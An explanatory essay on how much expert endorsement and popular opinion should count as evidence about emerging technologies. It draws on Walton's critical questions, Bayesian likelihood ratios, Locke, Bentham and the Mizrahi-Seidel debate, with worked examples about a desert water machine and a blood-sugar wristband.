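# Expert Endorsement and Popular Opinion as Evidence About New Technologies

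## What the two appeals claim, and why new technologies are hard to judge

Most people cannot test a new technology for themselves, so they judge it largely by who vouches for it and how many others believe in it. Suppose a woman who knows no engineering hears about a machine that draws drinking water out of desert air. A friend tells her that several leading scientists back it and that millions of people already believe in it. She has never seen the machine run and could not follow its design, so she has only these two endorsements to go on. An endorsement is a statement by a person or group that a claim about a technology is true, offered to others as a reason to believe it. Philosophers and psychologists still disagree about how much either kind of endorsement should change her mind.

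Both endorsements turn into arguments once she writes out the premises. Hahn and Hornikx (2015), in *A normative framework for argument quality*, give each a standard form that comes from the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton and his colleagues. Slightly simplified, the argument from authority, or *argumentum ad verecundiam*, runs:

- This source is an expert in a certain field.
- The source asserts that a claim within that field is true.
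- So, plausibly, the claim is true.

The appeal to popularity, or *argumentum ad populum*, is shorter:

- Everybody in a certain group accepts the claim.
- So the claim is true, or you should accept it.

Each appeal has a negative form, in which the expert or the group rejects the claim and the listener concludes that it is false. The argument from authority gives at least some indication of why the source might be right, since experts have knowledge. The appeal to popularity does not, so anyone who uses it still has to explain why the group would be in a position to know.

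### Proof, evidence and the likelihood ratio

Neither argument is a proof, because the premises of a proof must guarantee its conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Fallacies* traces this requirement to Aristotle's account of deduction. Every scientist in the country could back the water machine, and it could still produce nothing but warm air. Adding the premise that experts in the field never err would make the appeal to experts valid, but that premise is false. Logic textbooks have long listed both appeals as fallacies, and whether they deserve the label depends partly on whether anyone meant them as proofs.

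A fact is evidence for a claim if it makes the claim more probable, even if the claim could still easily be false. Arguments based on evidence are defeasible, meaning that new information can weaken or remove the support they give their conclusions. If the woman believes the scientists and then learns that none of them has watched the machine run, she loses most of her reason for believing, even though her friend told her nothing false.

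How much an endorsement should move her depends on two quantities. The prior probability is how likely the claim is before she takes the endorsement into account. The likelihood ratio is how probable the endorsement is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Bayes' theorem, which Hahn and Hornikx use as their standard for revising beliefs, combines the two, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

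$$\frac{P(h \mid e)}{P(\neg h \mid e)} = \frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid \neg h)} \times \frac{P(h)}{P(\neg h)}$$

Here *h* is the claim (the machine works) and *e* is the evidence (someone endorses it). The last fraction is the odds of *h* before the endorsement, the middle one is the likelihood ratio, and their product is the odds after it.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the machine has a 10% chance of working, or odds of 1 to 9. An expert would endorse it 90% of the time if it works and 30% of the time if it does not, because experts can be hasty too. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 30, or 3, so an endorsement raises the odds to 3 to 9 and the probability to 25%. The endorsement is good evidence, but the machine is still more likely to fail than to work. Counting machines gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such machines, 100 work, and the expert endorses 90 of those.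 The other 900 do not work, and the expert endorses 270 of them. So 90 of the 360 endorsed machines work, which is one in four.

Suppose an enthusiast would also endorse a working machine 90% of the time, but would endorse a failing one 85% of the time. The ratio drops to about 1.06, so the enthusiast's endorsement raises the probability that the machine works from 10% to only about 10.5%. The expert and the enthusiast are equally likely to endorse a working machine. The expert's endorsement is stronger evidence only because the expert is less likely to endorse a failing one, and listeners rarely know how likely that is.

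Evidence with a ratio of exactly 1 has no force. Hahn and Hornikx give the example of someone trying to find out whether London is a tourist destination. Seeing crowds with cameras supports the idea that it is, since they would be less likely in a city without tourists. Seeing cars with four wheels does not help, because they would be just as likely with or without tourists.

By the same arithmetic, an expert's silence can also be informative. If the expert looks at the machine and declines to endorse it, the probability that it works falls from 10% to under 2%, because the expert would rarely pass over a machine that worked. The prior matters as much as the endorser. Someone who began at 50% would end at 75% after hearing the expert's endorsement, and someone who began at 1% would end at about 3%. These two people could agree on exactly how reliable the expert is and still reach opposite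 opinions about the machine.

Popularity can be judged the same way, by comparing how likely millions of people would be to believe in the machine if it worked and if it did not. If most of the believers own one and drink from it every day, a machine that did not work would probably not keep so many of them convinced, so the ratio of the two probabilities is large. If they have only seen the advertisement, they would probably believe in it either way, so the ratio is close to 1 regardless of how many believers there are.

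### Four questions in one endorsement

Using a likelihood ratio requires a definite claim, but "leading scientists back it" could answer any of at least four questions.

One question is whether the machine works now, that is, how many litres it yields in a day, in how dry a place, and on how much power. A test can answer this, and a scientist who has run the test is well placed to report the result.

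Another question is what the machine will be able to do later, and when. Technology forecasting tries to answer questions like this. *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies*, from the US National Academies, defines it as predicting such things as when an invention will arrive, how well it will perform and how fast it will spread. Nobody can test the 2040 model yet. A physicist might know the most water a cubic metre of air can yield but have no special insight into what the machine will cost in fifteen years, because that depends on factories, rivals and the price of electricity.

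Judging a new technology also means judging its effects. A cheap source of water might let people settle where they could not live before, or give a government an excuse not to repair its pipes. Predicting such effects is a job for economists, hydrologists and people who study towns, and the inventor may know less about them than a local mayor does.

The last question is whether anyone should adopt the technology. The answer depends partly on values, which technical knowledge does not supply. The philosopher Fileva discussed a similar case in *What Do Experts Know?* in April 2020, when much of the world was in lockdown. People said they were following expert advice, by which they meant the advice of epidemiologists. But a lockdown also damages the economy and the mental health of people who live alone, and epidemiologists are not experts on either. Even if every harm and benefit were known,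 somebody would have to weigh them against each other, and Fileva sees no reason to think that training in epidemiology makes a person better at this. She adds that even unanimous advice from epidemiologists could contain parts that were ordinary opinion.

Fileva's point seems to me-too products and major inventions alike, and it applies to popularity as well.

 

Knowing the facts does not settle what to do, whether the endorsement comes from three scientists or from a crowd. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's stock example of the appeal to popularity, everyone has a car and can drive, so you should too. The argument goes from what people do to what you ought to do. Still, popularity has some bearing on adoption that it lacks elsewhere. If most people in a dry town want the machine, their wanting it is a reason for the town to consider buying one, since they will have to live with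 it, but it is not a reason to think the machine works.

### Who counts as an expert

The first premise of the argument from authority is "this source is an expert", so the argument depends on what "expert" means. The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, defines experts partly by the truth of their beliefs. They have more true beliefs in their field, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. They must also have a substantial body of true beliefs in absolute terms, so being slightly less wrong than a badly misinformed public is not enough. Finally, they must be able to use what they know to answer new questions. Goldman distinguishes experts in this sense from reputational experts, who are widely believed to be experts, rightly or wrongly.

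Counting true and false beliefs fails to identify experts in some cases. Croce, in *On What It Takes to Be an Expert*, describes a herbalist who suspends judgment on everything to do with an experimental cancer drug. The herbalist therefore has fewer false beliefs about the drug than the oncologists testing it, yet nobody would go to the herbalist to learn about it. Researchers who propose new theories may also acquire more false beliefs than a layperson who never thinks about the subject. Croce concludes that the mark of experts is their capacity to advance their field, while Goldman's later work emphasizes their capacity to help laypeople. Fileva requires deeper understanding and the ability to form justified beliefs without relying entirely on another expert. Someone who has read many books on cosmology may not meet that standard.

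For judging endorsements, we can define an expert as someone who has far more true beliefs about a field than most people and the skill to answer new questions in it. A novice is someone who cannot judge a disputed claim from their own knowledge of the field. Both the woman in the example and a Nobel laureate in medicine are novices about the machine.

On this definition, a person can be an expert without anyone knowing it. But Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik argue that people have expert authority only if the public appraises them as experts. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, replies that the public is not equipped to settle disagreements between experts.

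Goldman also distinguishes between a strong and a weak sense of "expert", and the distinction matters more for new technologies than for old ones. Experts in the strong sense are largely right about the main questions of their field, while experts in the weak sense know the evidence and their colleagues' views of it but may still be wrong about those questions. Once a field has settled its main questions, the two groups are mostly the same people. But when the main question is what a machine will do in 2040, an outsider can at best identify the people who know the evidence, and has to wait to learn which of them were right.

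### What makes a technology "emerging"

Rotolo, Hicks and Martin (2015) wanted a definition of "emerging technology" that researchers could measure. In *What Is an Emerging Technology?*, they searched the social science literature, found 12 studies that defined the term, and drew five attributes from them: radical novelty, relatively fast growth, coherence (the technology has a lasting identity of its own), prominent impact, and uncertainty and ambiguity. Endorsements of such technologies are hard to weigh because there tend to be few past cases, feedback tends to be slow, capabilities tend to keep changing, and the experts are often the people building the technology.

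Because there are so few past cases, the numbers in the worked example have no data behind them. For a new drug of a familiar type, one could base a figure like the 10% on how many similar drugs had succeeded. A radically novel machine has no such class of predecessors, or it has several and people disagree about which is the right one. The expert's 30% is just as hard to estimate, since that would take a record of failed machines the expert had evaluated. Rotolo and colleagues expect the problem to ease with time. Once a technology has matured, people know more about its possible outcomes and can perhaps put probabilities on them, though by then there is less need to ask an expert whether it will work.

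Feedback is slow because the most important effects of an emerging technology have yet to happen. An endorser who is wrong about them may keep a good reputation for years. Waiting for better evidence also has drawbacks, and governments have faced this problem with artificial intelligence. The law firm Wiggin, summarising the International AI Safety Report, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which the technology advances rapidly while evidence about its risks and how to reduce them arrives slowly.

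Capabilities also change, so an endorsement can go out of date while people are still repeating it. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, who led the writing of that same report, explains that they published an update between editions because a yearly edition could not keep up. Uses change too. Rotolo and colleagues recount how wireless technology began as laboratory equipment for measuring electromagnetic waves, then let people communicate with lighthouses that telegraph wires could not reach, then carried voices, and much later carried data over Wi-Fi. A physicist who vouched for the laboratory equipment could have been right about it without having any view on broadcasting. Rotolo and colleagues call this ambiguity rather than uncertainty because people lack the full list of possible outcomes, not just the odds on each, and groups with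 different values interpret the same technology differently.

One definition of emergence collected by Rotolo and colleagues includes an "expert community of practice", a group of specialists who take up a concept and keep reworking it. Early on, the specialists building a technology may be nearly the only people who understand it, and many of them have money or careers that depend on its success. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may choose to fund trials of their more promising drugs. But if company-sponsored studies nearly always come out well, a favourable result from one is, on its own, weaker evidence than a favourable result from a nonprofit study. Cancer drugs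 at least had nonprofit studies for comparison, but when only one laboratory has built a machine, there may be no one outside it who knows enough to give a second opinion.

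## The view that both appeals are fallacies

If nearly everyone who understands a machine has a stake in it, a listener might ignore what people say about it and ask for the evidence instead. The English philosopher John Locke defended something close to this attitude in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690). He also coined the term *argumentum ad verecundiam*, from the Latin for modesty or shame.

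Locke lists four ways in which people try to win agreement, or at least to silence opposition:

- *Ad verecundiam*: citing eminent people whom it would seem immodest to contradict.
- *Ad ignorantiam*: demanding that an opponent either accept the proof on offer or produce a better one.
- *Ad hominem*: pressing an opponent with the consequences of what they already believe or have conceded. (Today the phrase usually means a personal attack.)
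- *Ad judicium*: giving proofs drawn from the foundations of knowledge or probability.

Locke thought that only *ad judicium* arguments bring anyone closer to knowledge. He objects to *ad verecundiam* because a listener's respect for someone has no connection with whether that person is right. Suppose the woman from the earlier example sits next to a famous physicist who praises the water machine, and she is too shy to object. She would have kept just as quiet if the physicist had been wrong, so her silence has a likelihood ratio of 1. Locke allows that modesty may make a person more ready to receive the truth, but he says the truth has to come from proofs and from "light arising from the nature of things themselves".

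I think this is correct, but it shows only that the woman's silence is not evidence. The physicist's opinion could still be evidence, since the physicist formed it before her shyness could have had any effect. Locke also accepts proofs from probability, and a record of being right about nine machines out of ten seems to be one.

### Bentham's conditions

Jeremy Bentham, the philosopher and legal reformer, was more specific about when authority deserves weight. In *The Book of Fallacies*, published in English in 1824, he complained that opponents of reform in Parliament cited authorities to avoid arguing. But he began by saying that a legitimate appeal depends on how much the person knows about the matter, how honest they are, how close their opinion is to the question at hand, and how accurately it has reached the listener. The woman's appeal already has a problem with accuracy, because she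 has only her friend's report of what the scientists think.

Bentham ranked professional opinion highest because professionals have the means to find things out and a motive to get them right, since they lose money if they are wrong. He ranked power, wealth and general reputation lower because they make information easier to get but don't give anyone a reason to get it. A rich investor's opinion of the water machine would rank high on Bentham's scale only if the investor stood to lose from being wrong and had looked into the machine.

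Bentham also thought that an interest opposed to the public's could give an opinion negative weight, making it a reason to believe the opposite. One of his examples was lawyers who profited from slow and expensive court procedures. If a lawyer praises every procedure, good or bad, the praise has a likelihood ratio of 1 and we learn nothing from it. The ratio falls below 1 only if lawyers are more likely to praise the bad procedures. With invented numbers, if they praise 80% of wasteful procedures and 40% of efficient ones, the ratio is one half, and their praise is evidence of waste. Bentham gave extra weight to opinions that go against the speaker's interest, as when a manufacturer admits that the machine stops working in winter.

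Bentham saw nothing wrong with citing a professional in medicine, chemistry, astronomy or the mechanical arts to people who could not follow the arguments. He thought the fallacy was to offer a name in place of arguments that the audience could have followed. So the woman may rely on engineers to tell her whether the machine works. A town council that quotes a Nobel laureate on whether to buy machines or mend the pipes commits this fallacy, at least if the councillors can compare the costs themselves.

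He was more critical of appeals to popularity. He argued that extra believers add nothing unless each of them has the means and motives to get the matter right. Otherwise, England would have to return to Catholicism, which it had professed for centuries, or adopt a religion with a large following elsewhere. This is a good argument against treating popularity as proof, because it would then prove incompatible things in different places. It is less effective against treating popularity as weak evidence, because conflicting evidence can still be useful.

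In *Topics*, Aristotle gave common opinion a more modest role, as the starting point for dialectic, the kind of reasoning that people use in debate. He counted an opinion as generally accepted if it was held by everyone, by the majority, or by the philosophers (all of them, most of them or the most illustrious). Demonstration, by contrast, starts from premises that are true and primary. Debaters can use an accepted opinion as a premise and examine what follows from it, whereas in the appeal to popularity, the opinion's acceptance is taken to establish that it is true.

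### The blatant appeal to popularity

Modern textbooks also tend to be harder on popularity than on authority. *Is an Appeal to Popularity a Fallacy of Popularity?* (Dedrick, 2019) discusses the treatment of popularity in *Logical Self-Defence*, a well-known textbook by Johnson and Blair. They describe a "blatant" form of the argument, which concludes that a claim is true because everyone believes it. They call this inference outrageous because it rests only on the number of believers. Changing "everyone" to "most people" does not make the inference any better.

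But Johnson and Blair doubt that many people really argue this way. They think that most have a less blatant form in mind:

- Many people believe the claim.
- When many people believe something, there are likely to be good reasons for it.
- So the claim is true.

Here the speaker cites a belief's popularity in place of the reasons for it, and the argument is as good as its second premise. Johnson and Blair give the example of a community where everyone believes that the fish in a nearby lake are contaminated. A visitor would be wise not to eat the fish, because the locals live beside the lake and probably would not all believe this if nothing were wrong with it.

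Dedrick adds that the less blatant form becomes the blatant one if the speaker accepts the second premise as a general rule and never asks what the reasons are in the case at hand. The rule is especially doubtful for new technologies. People who live beside a lake have years of experience with it, but millions can come to believe in a water machine within a month even if none of them has drunk from one. Dedrick also defends some blatant appeals, using a theorem about majority votes.

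### Neither inference is valid

Neither appeal is deductively valid, and this is the simplest argument for calling both fallacies. But the same objection applies to nearly everything we believe about machines. For example, if fifty water machines have passed inspection, it does not follow that the fifty-first will.

A fallacy must have a more specific fault than being invalid. Dedrick makes the comparison with hasty generalisation, which means drawing a general conclusion from too few cases. Such arguments are invalid, but their fault is the size of the sample. Anyone who calls the two appeals fallacies needs to name a comparable fault, and textbooks have had trouble doing so for the appeal to authority. Coleman (1995), in *There is no Fallacy of Arguing from Authority*, points out that many of them list the appeal under fallacies and then say that it is only sometimes one. Irving Copi's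 *Introduction to Logic* did this in 1961. By the 1998 edition, Copi and his co-author Carl Cohen were telling students that relying on an expert authority's judgment is not a fallacy.

### Whether known reasons make an endorsement redundant

A better argument is that endorsements are redundant, because the experts presumably have reasons for their opinion, and once we have those reasons we no longer need the opinion. Mizrahi (2013), in *Why Arguments from Expert Opinion are Weak Arguments*, puts this as a dilemma. If an expert's claim rests on evidence, we can appeal to the evidence directly and "cut the middleman". If it does not, the lack of evidence is a stronger reason to reject the claim than the expert's word is to accept it.

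Likelihood ratios show when this works. Let *r* be the reasons, as the listener understands them, and let *h* and *e* be the claim and the endorsement as before. Then:

$$\frac{P(h \mid r, e)}{P(\neg h \mid r, e)} = \frac{P(e \mid h, r)}{P(e \mid \neg h, r)} \times \frac{P(h \mid r)}{P(\neg h \mid r)}$$

The middle fraction is now the likelihood ratio of the endorsement for someone who already knows the reasons for it. Suppose the scientists endorse the machine only because it filled a tank in a locked room, and the woman watched the same test and could read the gauge. If the test was misleading, it misled the scientists too, so they would endorse the machine even if it didn't work. The ratio is therefore 1, and she can ignore their endorsement.

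Suppose instead that the reason is a forty-page design calculation. The woman has a copy but cannot tell whether it is sound. Say that half of such calculations are sound, and that a machine works 90% of the time if its calculation is sound and 10% of the time if it is not. Before hearing from anyone, she should give the machine a 50% chance of working. Then an independent engineer, who endorses 90% of sound calculations and 20% of unsound ones, reads the calculation and endorses it.

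Out of 1,000 calculations, the engineer endorses 450 of the 500 sound ones and 100 of the 500 unsound ones. Of the 550 machines with endorsed calculations, 415 work (405 with sound calculations and 10 with unsound ones), or about 75%. The endorsement therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 3 and should raise the woman's confidence that the machine works from 50% to about 75%, even though she already has everything the engineer has seen.

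The ratio depends on who is listening:

| Listener | Chance the machine works, before the endorsement | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot assess the calculation | 50% | 75% |
| Is 90% sure the calculation is sound | 82% | 88% |
| Has established that it is sound | 90% | 90% |

The endorsement is redundant only for the last listener. Bentham noticed the same pattern, writing that listeners need authority more when they have less information of their own.

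Endorsements can also carry information that nobody has stated. Seidel (2014), in *Throwing The Baby Out With The Water*, imagines asking the coach of China's national football team about a match between a rich club with expensive players and a poorer one. If the coach honestly predicts that the poorer club will win, it is rational to believe the prediction, even for someone who knows about the expensive players, because the surprising forecast is a sign that the coach knows something else, such as an injury.

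Mizrahi anticipates part of this, granting that we might need the middleman to explain the evidence and that the existence of evidence can be a reason for belief even if we cannot access it. But the woman cannot check the explanation either, and she may have only the expert's word that the evidence exists, so in both cases she is still relying on expert opinion.

The redundancy argument is stronger against appeals to popularity. If 10,000 people who know no more engineering than the woman found the same calculation convincing, they were probably no better than she was at spotting a mistake. Once she knows that they relied only on that calculation, their number should hardly affect her view.

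### How eminence silences questions

Locke also worried that people who cite a great name tend to treat anyone who still disagrees as impudent. According to *Two Kinds Of Arguments From Authority In The Ad Verecundiam Fallacy* (2014), Walton explains this by saying that listeners confuse two kinds of authority. A doctor who recommends a medicine gives an expert opinion, and the patient may ask what it is based on. But when a doctor revokes an elderly patient's driving licence, that is a ruling, which takes effect because of the doctor's official position. Someone who mistakes the opinion for a ruling will feel that questions are out of place and will not ask the critical ones that Walton thinks every appeal to an expert should leave open.

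Popularity can have the same effect, especially popularity among fashionable people. Lander University's *Ad Verecundiam (Argument from Authority) Explained with Examples* describes a "snob appeal" variety of the fallacy, which cites the beliefs or practices of an elite. A person who hears that all the clever people have ordered a water machine may be embarrassed to ask whether anyone has tested it.

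Strictly speaking, this is an objection to how people use endorsements. If an expert endorses working machines three times as often as failing ones, the endorsement is evidence with a ratio of 3, however pompously somebody quotes it. But the ratio may fall if nobody questions the experts. Experts who expect no challenge have less reason to check their work and may start endorsing more machines that fail. Bentham described legal opinion growing like an avalanche, with one writer throwing out a loose thought, the next repeating it, and another citing them both. The opinion then looks well supported, although nobody has examined it since the beginning.

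### Whether experts are more accurate than novices

Mizrahi also has an argument that does not depend on redundancy. He argues that an appeal to an expert is weak unless the expert's assertion makes a claim significantly more likely to be true, and that research on expertise shows it does not. By "weak" he means that the premises give little or no support to begin with, which is a stronger criticism than calling the argument defeasible.

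One of his examples is cold fusion. In 1989 the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. Other scientists tried to replicate the result and failed. Mizrahi accepts that a few such cases would not be enough, so he turns to broader studies:

- Philip Tetlock's long-running study of predictions by academics, economists, policymakers and journalists found them only slightly more accurate than chance.
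- David Freedman's survey of expert error reported that about two-thirds of the findings in top medical journals are rejected within a few years, and that one diagnosis in twelve is wrong in a way that could cause significant harm.
- Robyn Dawes found that clinical psychologists got no better results from therapy than non-experts did.
- Colin Camerer and Eric Johnson found that experts' decisions were often no more accurate than those of non-experts, and much less accurate than decision aids such as step-by-step procedures.

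Mizrahi asks whether anyone would trust a watch that was right 55% of the time. That accuracy is poor for a yes-or-no question, where it gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, enough to raise a 10% chance to 12%. But a watch face can show 720 different times, so a watch that showed the correct minute 55% of the time would do far better than chance. The same goes for diagnosis, where there are many possible illnesses and a guess would usually be wrong. Even if one diagnosis in twelve is dangerously wrong, most are not. Mizrahi also cites a Chicago emergency room where staff identified heart attacks with 75% accuracy using their own judgment and 95% using a decision procedure. This strongly supports using the procedure, but it hardly shows that the staff were guessing. And since an emerging technology has few past cases, a procedure with a proven record may not exist yet.

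In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* (2018), Mizrahi considered whether experts deserve trust because they are less biased than other people. He searched a research database and found 17 relevant studies, none of which reported that experts were immune to bias. The studies differed on whether experts were less biased than novices. Expert clinicians were less prone than students to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, and irrelevant context swayed fingerprint examiners less than it swayed novices. But in another study, experts overweighted signs of pathology even more than novices did.

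Mizrahi's conclusion that expert judgment is not evidence depends on the premise that only people free of novices' biases can provide evidence, which seems much too strong. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high is biased, but it still shows whether someone has gained weight. Similarly, a surgeon and a patient may both be overconfident, but the surgeon still knows far more about the operation.

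### The replies to Mizrahi

Seidel's main reply is that Mizrahi generalises from a special kind of statement. Tetlock studied predictions, which are risky because they go beyond what is known, but experts also report settled facts. A historian who is very bad at predicting wars may still be reliable about when the last one ended. Seidel adds that nearly all the studies come from politics, medicine, psychology and economics, where many factors interact, and that the results might not apply to physics or chemistry.

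Seidel also distinguishes between being an expert and being taken for one. He says that if a supposed expert does no better than a coin toss, we should conclude that this person is not an expert. He admits that this risks protecting expertise from any counterevidence, since every failure would just show that someone was not an expert. The distinction would also do little to help the woman, who can only consult people who are taken for experts.

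When later research overturns a medical finding, Seidel thinks we should judge the experts by what people could have known at the time. Aristotle's ignorance of DNA does not mean he wasn't an expert in biology. That seems a fair way to judge Aristotle, but a patient who takes a drug because of a mistaken finding is no better off if the mistake was reasonable.

Seidel's last point is that Mizrahi's argument undermines itself, since Mizrahi presumably knows that cold fusion failed only because other scientists said they could not reproduce it. Mizrahi answers that he relies on the results of experiments, not on anyone's judgment, and that scientists can trust each other to follow proper procedures without taking each other's word for what is true. He cites the Royal Society's motto, *Nullius in verba*, or "take nobody's word for it". I side with Seidel. The motto is good advice for people who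 can run the experiments themselves, but anyone who did not run them has to take someone's word that they took place and came out as reported.

Hinton (2015), in *Mizrahi and Seidel*, agrees with Mizrahi that the evidence shows expert predictions to be unreliable, but agrees with Seidel that this does not discredit expert opinion in general. Seidel, in *The Real Struggle*, agreed with Hinton that the narrower claim about predictions would be far less controversial but also rather uninteresting. It may be uninteresting to logicians, but it matters a great deal for new technologies, because much of what scientists say when they endorse an unfinished machine is prediction.

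Some of the unreliability may also arise after the expert has spoken. Botting (2018) argues in *Two Types of Arguments from Position to Know* that an expert's testimony cannot justify more confidence in the listener than the expert has, and that Mizrahi's case is weaker for overlooking this. If a physicist says that the water machine has perhaps a 60% chance of working by 2040, and the friend reports that a leading physicist backs it, the woman may end up far more confident than the physicist was. If the machine then fails, that does not necessarily mean the physicist's forecast was bad.

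## The view that both appeals are evidence of varying strength

The woman could have caught that exaggeration by asking exactly what the physicist said. Douglas Walton thought that listeners should ask questions like this about every endorsement, and that an appeal to experts or to popular opinion can be reasonable if the answers are good. Ulrike Hahn, Adam Harris, Jos Hornikx and others agree that both appeals can be reasonable. But they want listeners to work out how much each endorsement should change the probability that a claim is true, and they doubt that listeners can do this with a list of questions.

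### Walton's schemes and questions

Walton (1997), in *Appeal to Expert Opinion*, offered a method for telling reasonable appeals to experts from fallacious ones in everyday argument. He gives each common type of argument a scheme, which is a template like the standard forms of the two appeals, and a set of critical questions to test it. The six questions for expert opinion, under the names they have in *Two Kinds Of Arguments From Authority In The Ad Verecundiam Fallacy*, are roughly:

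- Expertise: how credible is this person as an expert?
- Field: does the claim fall within the person's own field?
- Opinion: what did the person actually say, and does it imply the claim?
- Trustworthiness: is the person honest, careful and unbiased?
- Consistency: do other experts say the same?
- Backup evidence: does the person have evidence for the claim?

The scheme for popular opinion has only three questions:

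- Do most people in the group really accept the claim?
- Does any other evidence suggest that the claim is false?
- Why would this majority be likely to be right?

Suppose a man with diabetes sees an advertisement for a wristband that measures blood sugar through the skin. According to the advertisement, a leading professor of heart surgery backs the wristband and two million people wear it. He wants to know whether it is accurate enough to replace pricking his finger.

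The professor does well on expertise, since she runs a department at a teaching hospital and has published for twenty years. She does less well on field, because heart surgeons see many patients with diabetes but few know much about optical sensors. Hahn and Hornikx reproduce a longer list of sub-questions from Walton and his colleagues, and two apply here: how close is the expert's field to the one in question, and is the expert up to date if that field is changing quickly?

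The man then looks up what the professor said. She called the wristband promising for people who never test their blood, which does not imply that anyone should stop testing. He checks her trustworthiness and learns that the manufacturer paid her to give a talk. He checks her consistency with other experts and finds two diabetes specialists who compared the wristband with blood tests and saw its readings drift after meals. Her evidence was a company trial with forty healthy volunteers. Healthy people's blood sugar stays within a narrow range, so a wristband that always displayed the average would have looked fairly accurate.

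He first has to decide which group the advertisement's appeal to popularity is about. Two million wearers are a small minority of people with diabetes, and some of them may have bought the wristband without any opinion on its accuracy. The specialists' measurements are evidence against the claim, no matter who believes it. A wearer who also pricks a finger every day would soon notice bad readings, so if most wearers do this, their continued use of the wristband is some evidence that it is accurate. If most are healthy people who were curious, they had nothing to compare its readings with.

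Under the rules in *Two Kinds Of Arguments From Authority In The Ad Verecundiam Fallacy*, an argument from authority is suspended as soon as someone asks one of the six questions, and it is restored if the answer is adequate. The questioner must then ask another question or accept the argument. Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, recommends questioning experts in this way over deciding whether to trust them. He compares it to how a sensible patient listens to a doctor's advice and asks about the parts that seem doubtful.

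Walton also uses the philosopher John Pollock's distinction between rebutters and undercutters. A rebutter is a reason to think that a claim is false, while an undercutter only stops another reason from supporting the claim. If an object looks red and you learn that a red lamp is shining on it, you have lost your reason for thinking it is red, but it may still be red. The specialists' measurements are a rebutter because they give the man a reason to think that the wristband is inaccurate. The speaking fee gives him no such reason, so it is an undercutter.

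The questions are hard to answer without some knowledge of the field. *Expert Authority And Ad Verecundiam Arguments* (2010) points out that a listener would have to know about disciplines, credentials, other experts' claims and what counts as evidence. The man could answer as many of them as he did because the interview, the fee and the trial happened to be public.

### When the fault lies in the discussion

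Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst put the fault somewhere else. In their theory, pragma-dialectics, the purpose of an argument is to resolve a disagreement by reasonable discussion, and a fallacy is a move that breaks the rules of such a discussion. *Expert Authority And Ad Verecundiam Arguments* sums up the contrast by saying that Walton looks for an incorrect authority and pragma-dialecticians look for an incorrect appeal. It describes three rules that an appeal to authority can break, and the man could meet all three violations in one shop:

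- He asks the saleswoman to defend her claim that the wristband is accurate. She names the professor and refuses to say any more. This breaks the rule that people must defend their claims when asked.
- She does offer an argument, but it rests on a heart surgeon's opinion of an optical sensor. This breaks the rule that an argument must use an appropriate scheme and apply it correctly.
- She points to a photograph of the professor with the prime minister. This breaks the rule of relevance, because the photograph is there to impress him and is not an argument at all.

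This approach catches a case that Walton's six questions miss. Suppose the saleswoman accurately quotes an excellent, unpaid diabetes specialist, but only to avoid handing over trial results that the man could have read for himself. The specialist satisfies all six questions, but the saleswoman is still being evasive. The approach also fits Locke's complaint about people who use a great name to shame others into silence.

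However, the man mainly wants to know whether the wristband works, and he can't learn that from the rules of discussion. The specialist's opinion is just as good as evidence when the saleswoman uses it to dodge a question. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) makes a similar objection to theories that rely on rules of discussion. It compares the argument that ghosts exist because nobody has proven otherwise with the argument that a drug is safe because fifty published studies found no side effects. Both arguments infer a conclusion from a lack of contrary evidence, and a speaker could offer either one politely and in good faith, but only the argument about the drug is any good. So we also need a standard for the content of arguments, and the paper proposes probability theory.

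### How the source sets the likelihood ratio

On the Bayesian account, the man should ask how much more likely the professor would be to endorse an accurate wristband than an inaccurate one. This is the likelihood ratio from the water machine example. The new part is how the ratio depends on the professor herself. Let *h* be the claim that the wristband is accurate, *e* the professor's endorsement, and *rel* the possibility that she is a reliable source. Hahn and colleagues split the probability of an endorsement into two cases:

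$$P(e \mid h) = P(e \mid h, rel)\,P(rel) + P(e \mid h, \neg rel)\,P(\neg rel)$$

The same equation with ¬*h* in place of *h* gives the probability that she would endorse an inaccurate wristband. Dividing the probability that she would endorse an accurate wristband by this probability gives the likelihood ratio.

*The Appeal to Expert Opinion* (Harris, Hahn and colleagues, 2015) treats an expert's expertise and trustworthiness as separate factors. This makes sense because an honest professor may not understand sensors, and a professor who understands them may still say what the manufacturer wants to hear.

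The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the professor is reliable only if she understands the device and reports honestly. If she is reliable, she endorses 90% of accurate devices and 10% of inaccurate ones. If she is not, she endorses 80% of devices, accurate or not. The man starts out thinking there is an 80% chance that she understands the device and a 75% chance that she is honest. If her understanding and honesty are unrelated, there is a 60% chance that she is reliable.

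She would then endorse an accurate wristband with a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 86%. She would endorse an inaccurate one with a probability of 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 38%. The likelihood ratio is about 2.3. If the man gave the wristband a 50% chance of being accurate before he heard from her, he should now give it 69%. The table shows how this changes with his opinion of her:

| What he thinks of the professor | Chance she is reliable | Likelihood ratio | Chance the wristband is accurate |
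|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly understands it, certainly honest | 100% | 9 | 90% |
| 80% likely to understand it, 75% likely to be honest | 60% | 2.3 | 69% |
| The fee lowers his estimate of her honesty to 50% | 40% | 1.6 | 62% |
| Her field also lowers his estimate of her understanding to 40% | 20% | 1.2 | 55% |
| Certainly unreliable | 0% | 1 | 50% |

The expert's fee and field each weaken the endorsement but still leave it some weight as evidence. Under the rule that an argument stops counting when someone questions it, the endorsement would count in full or not at all.

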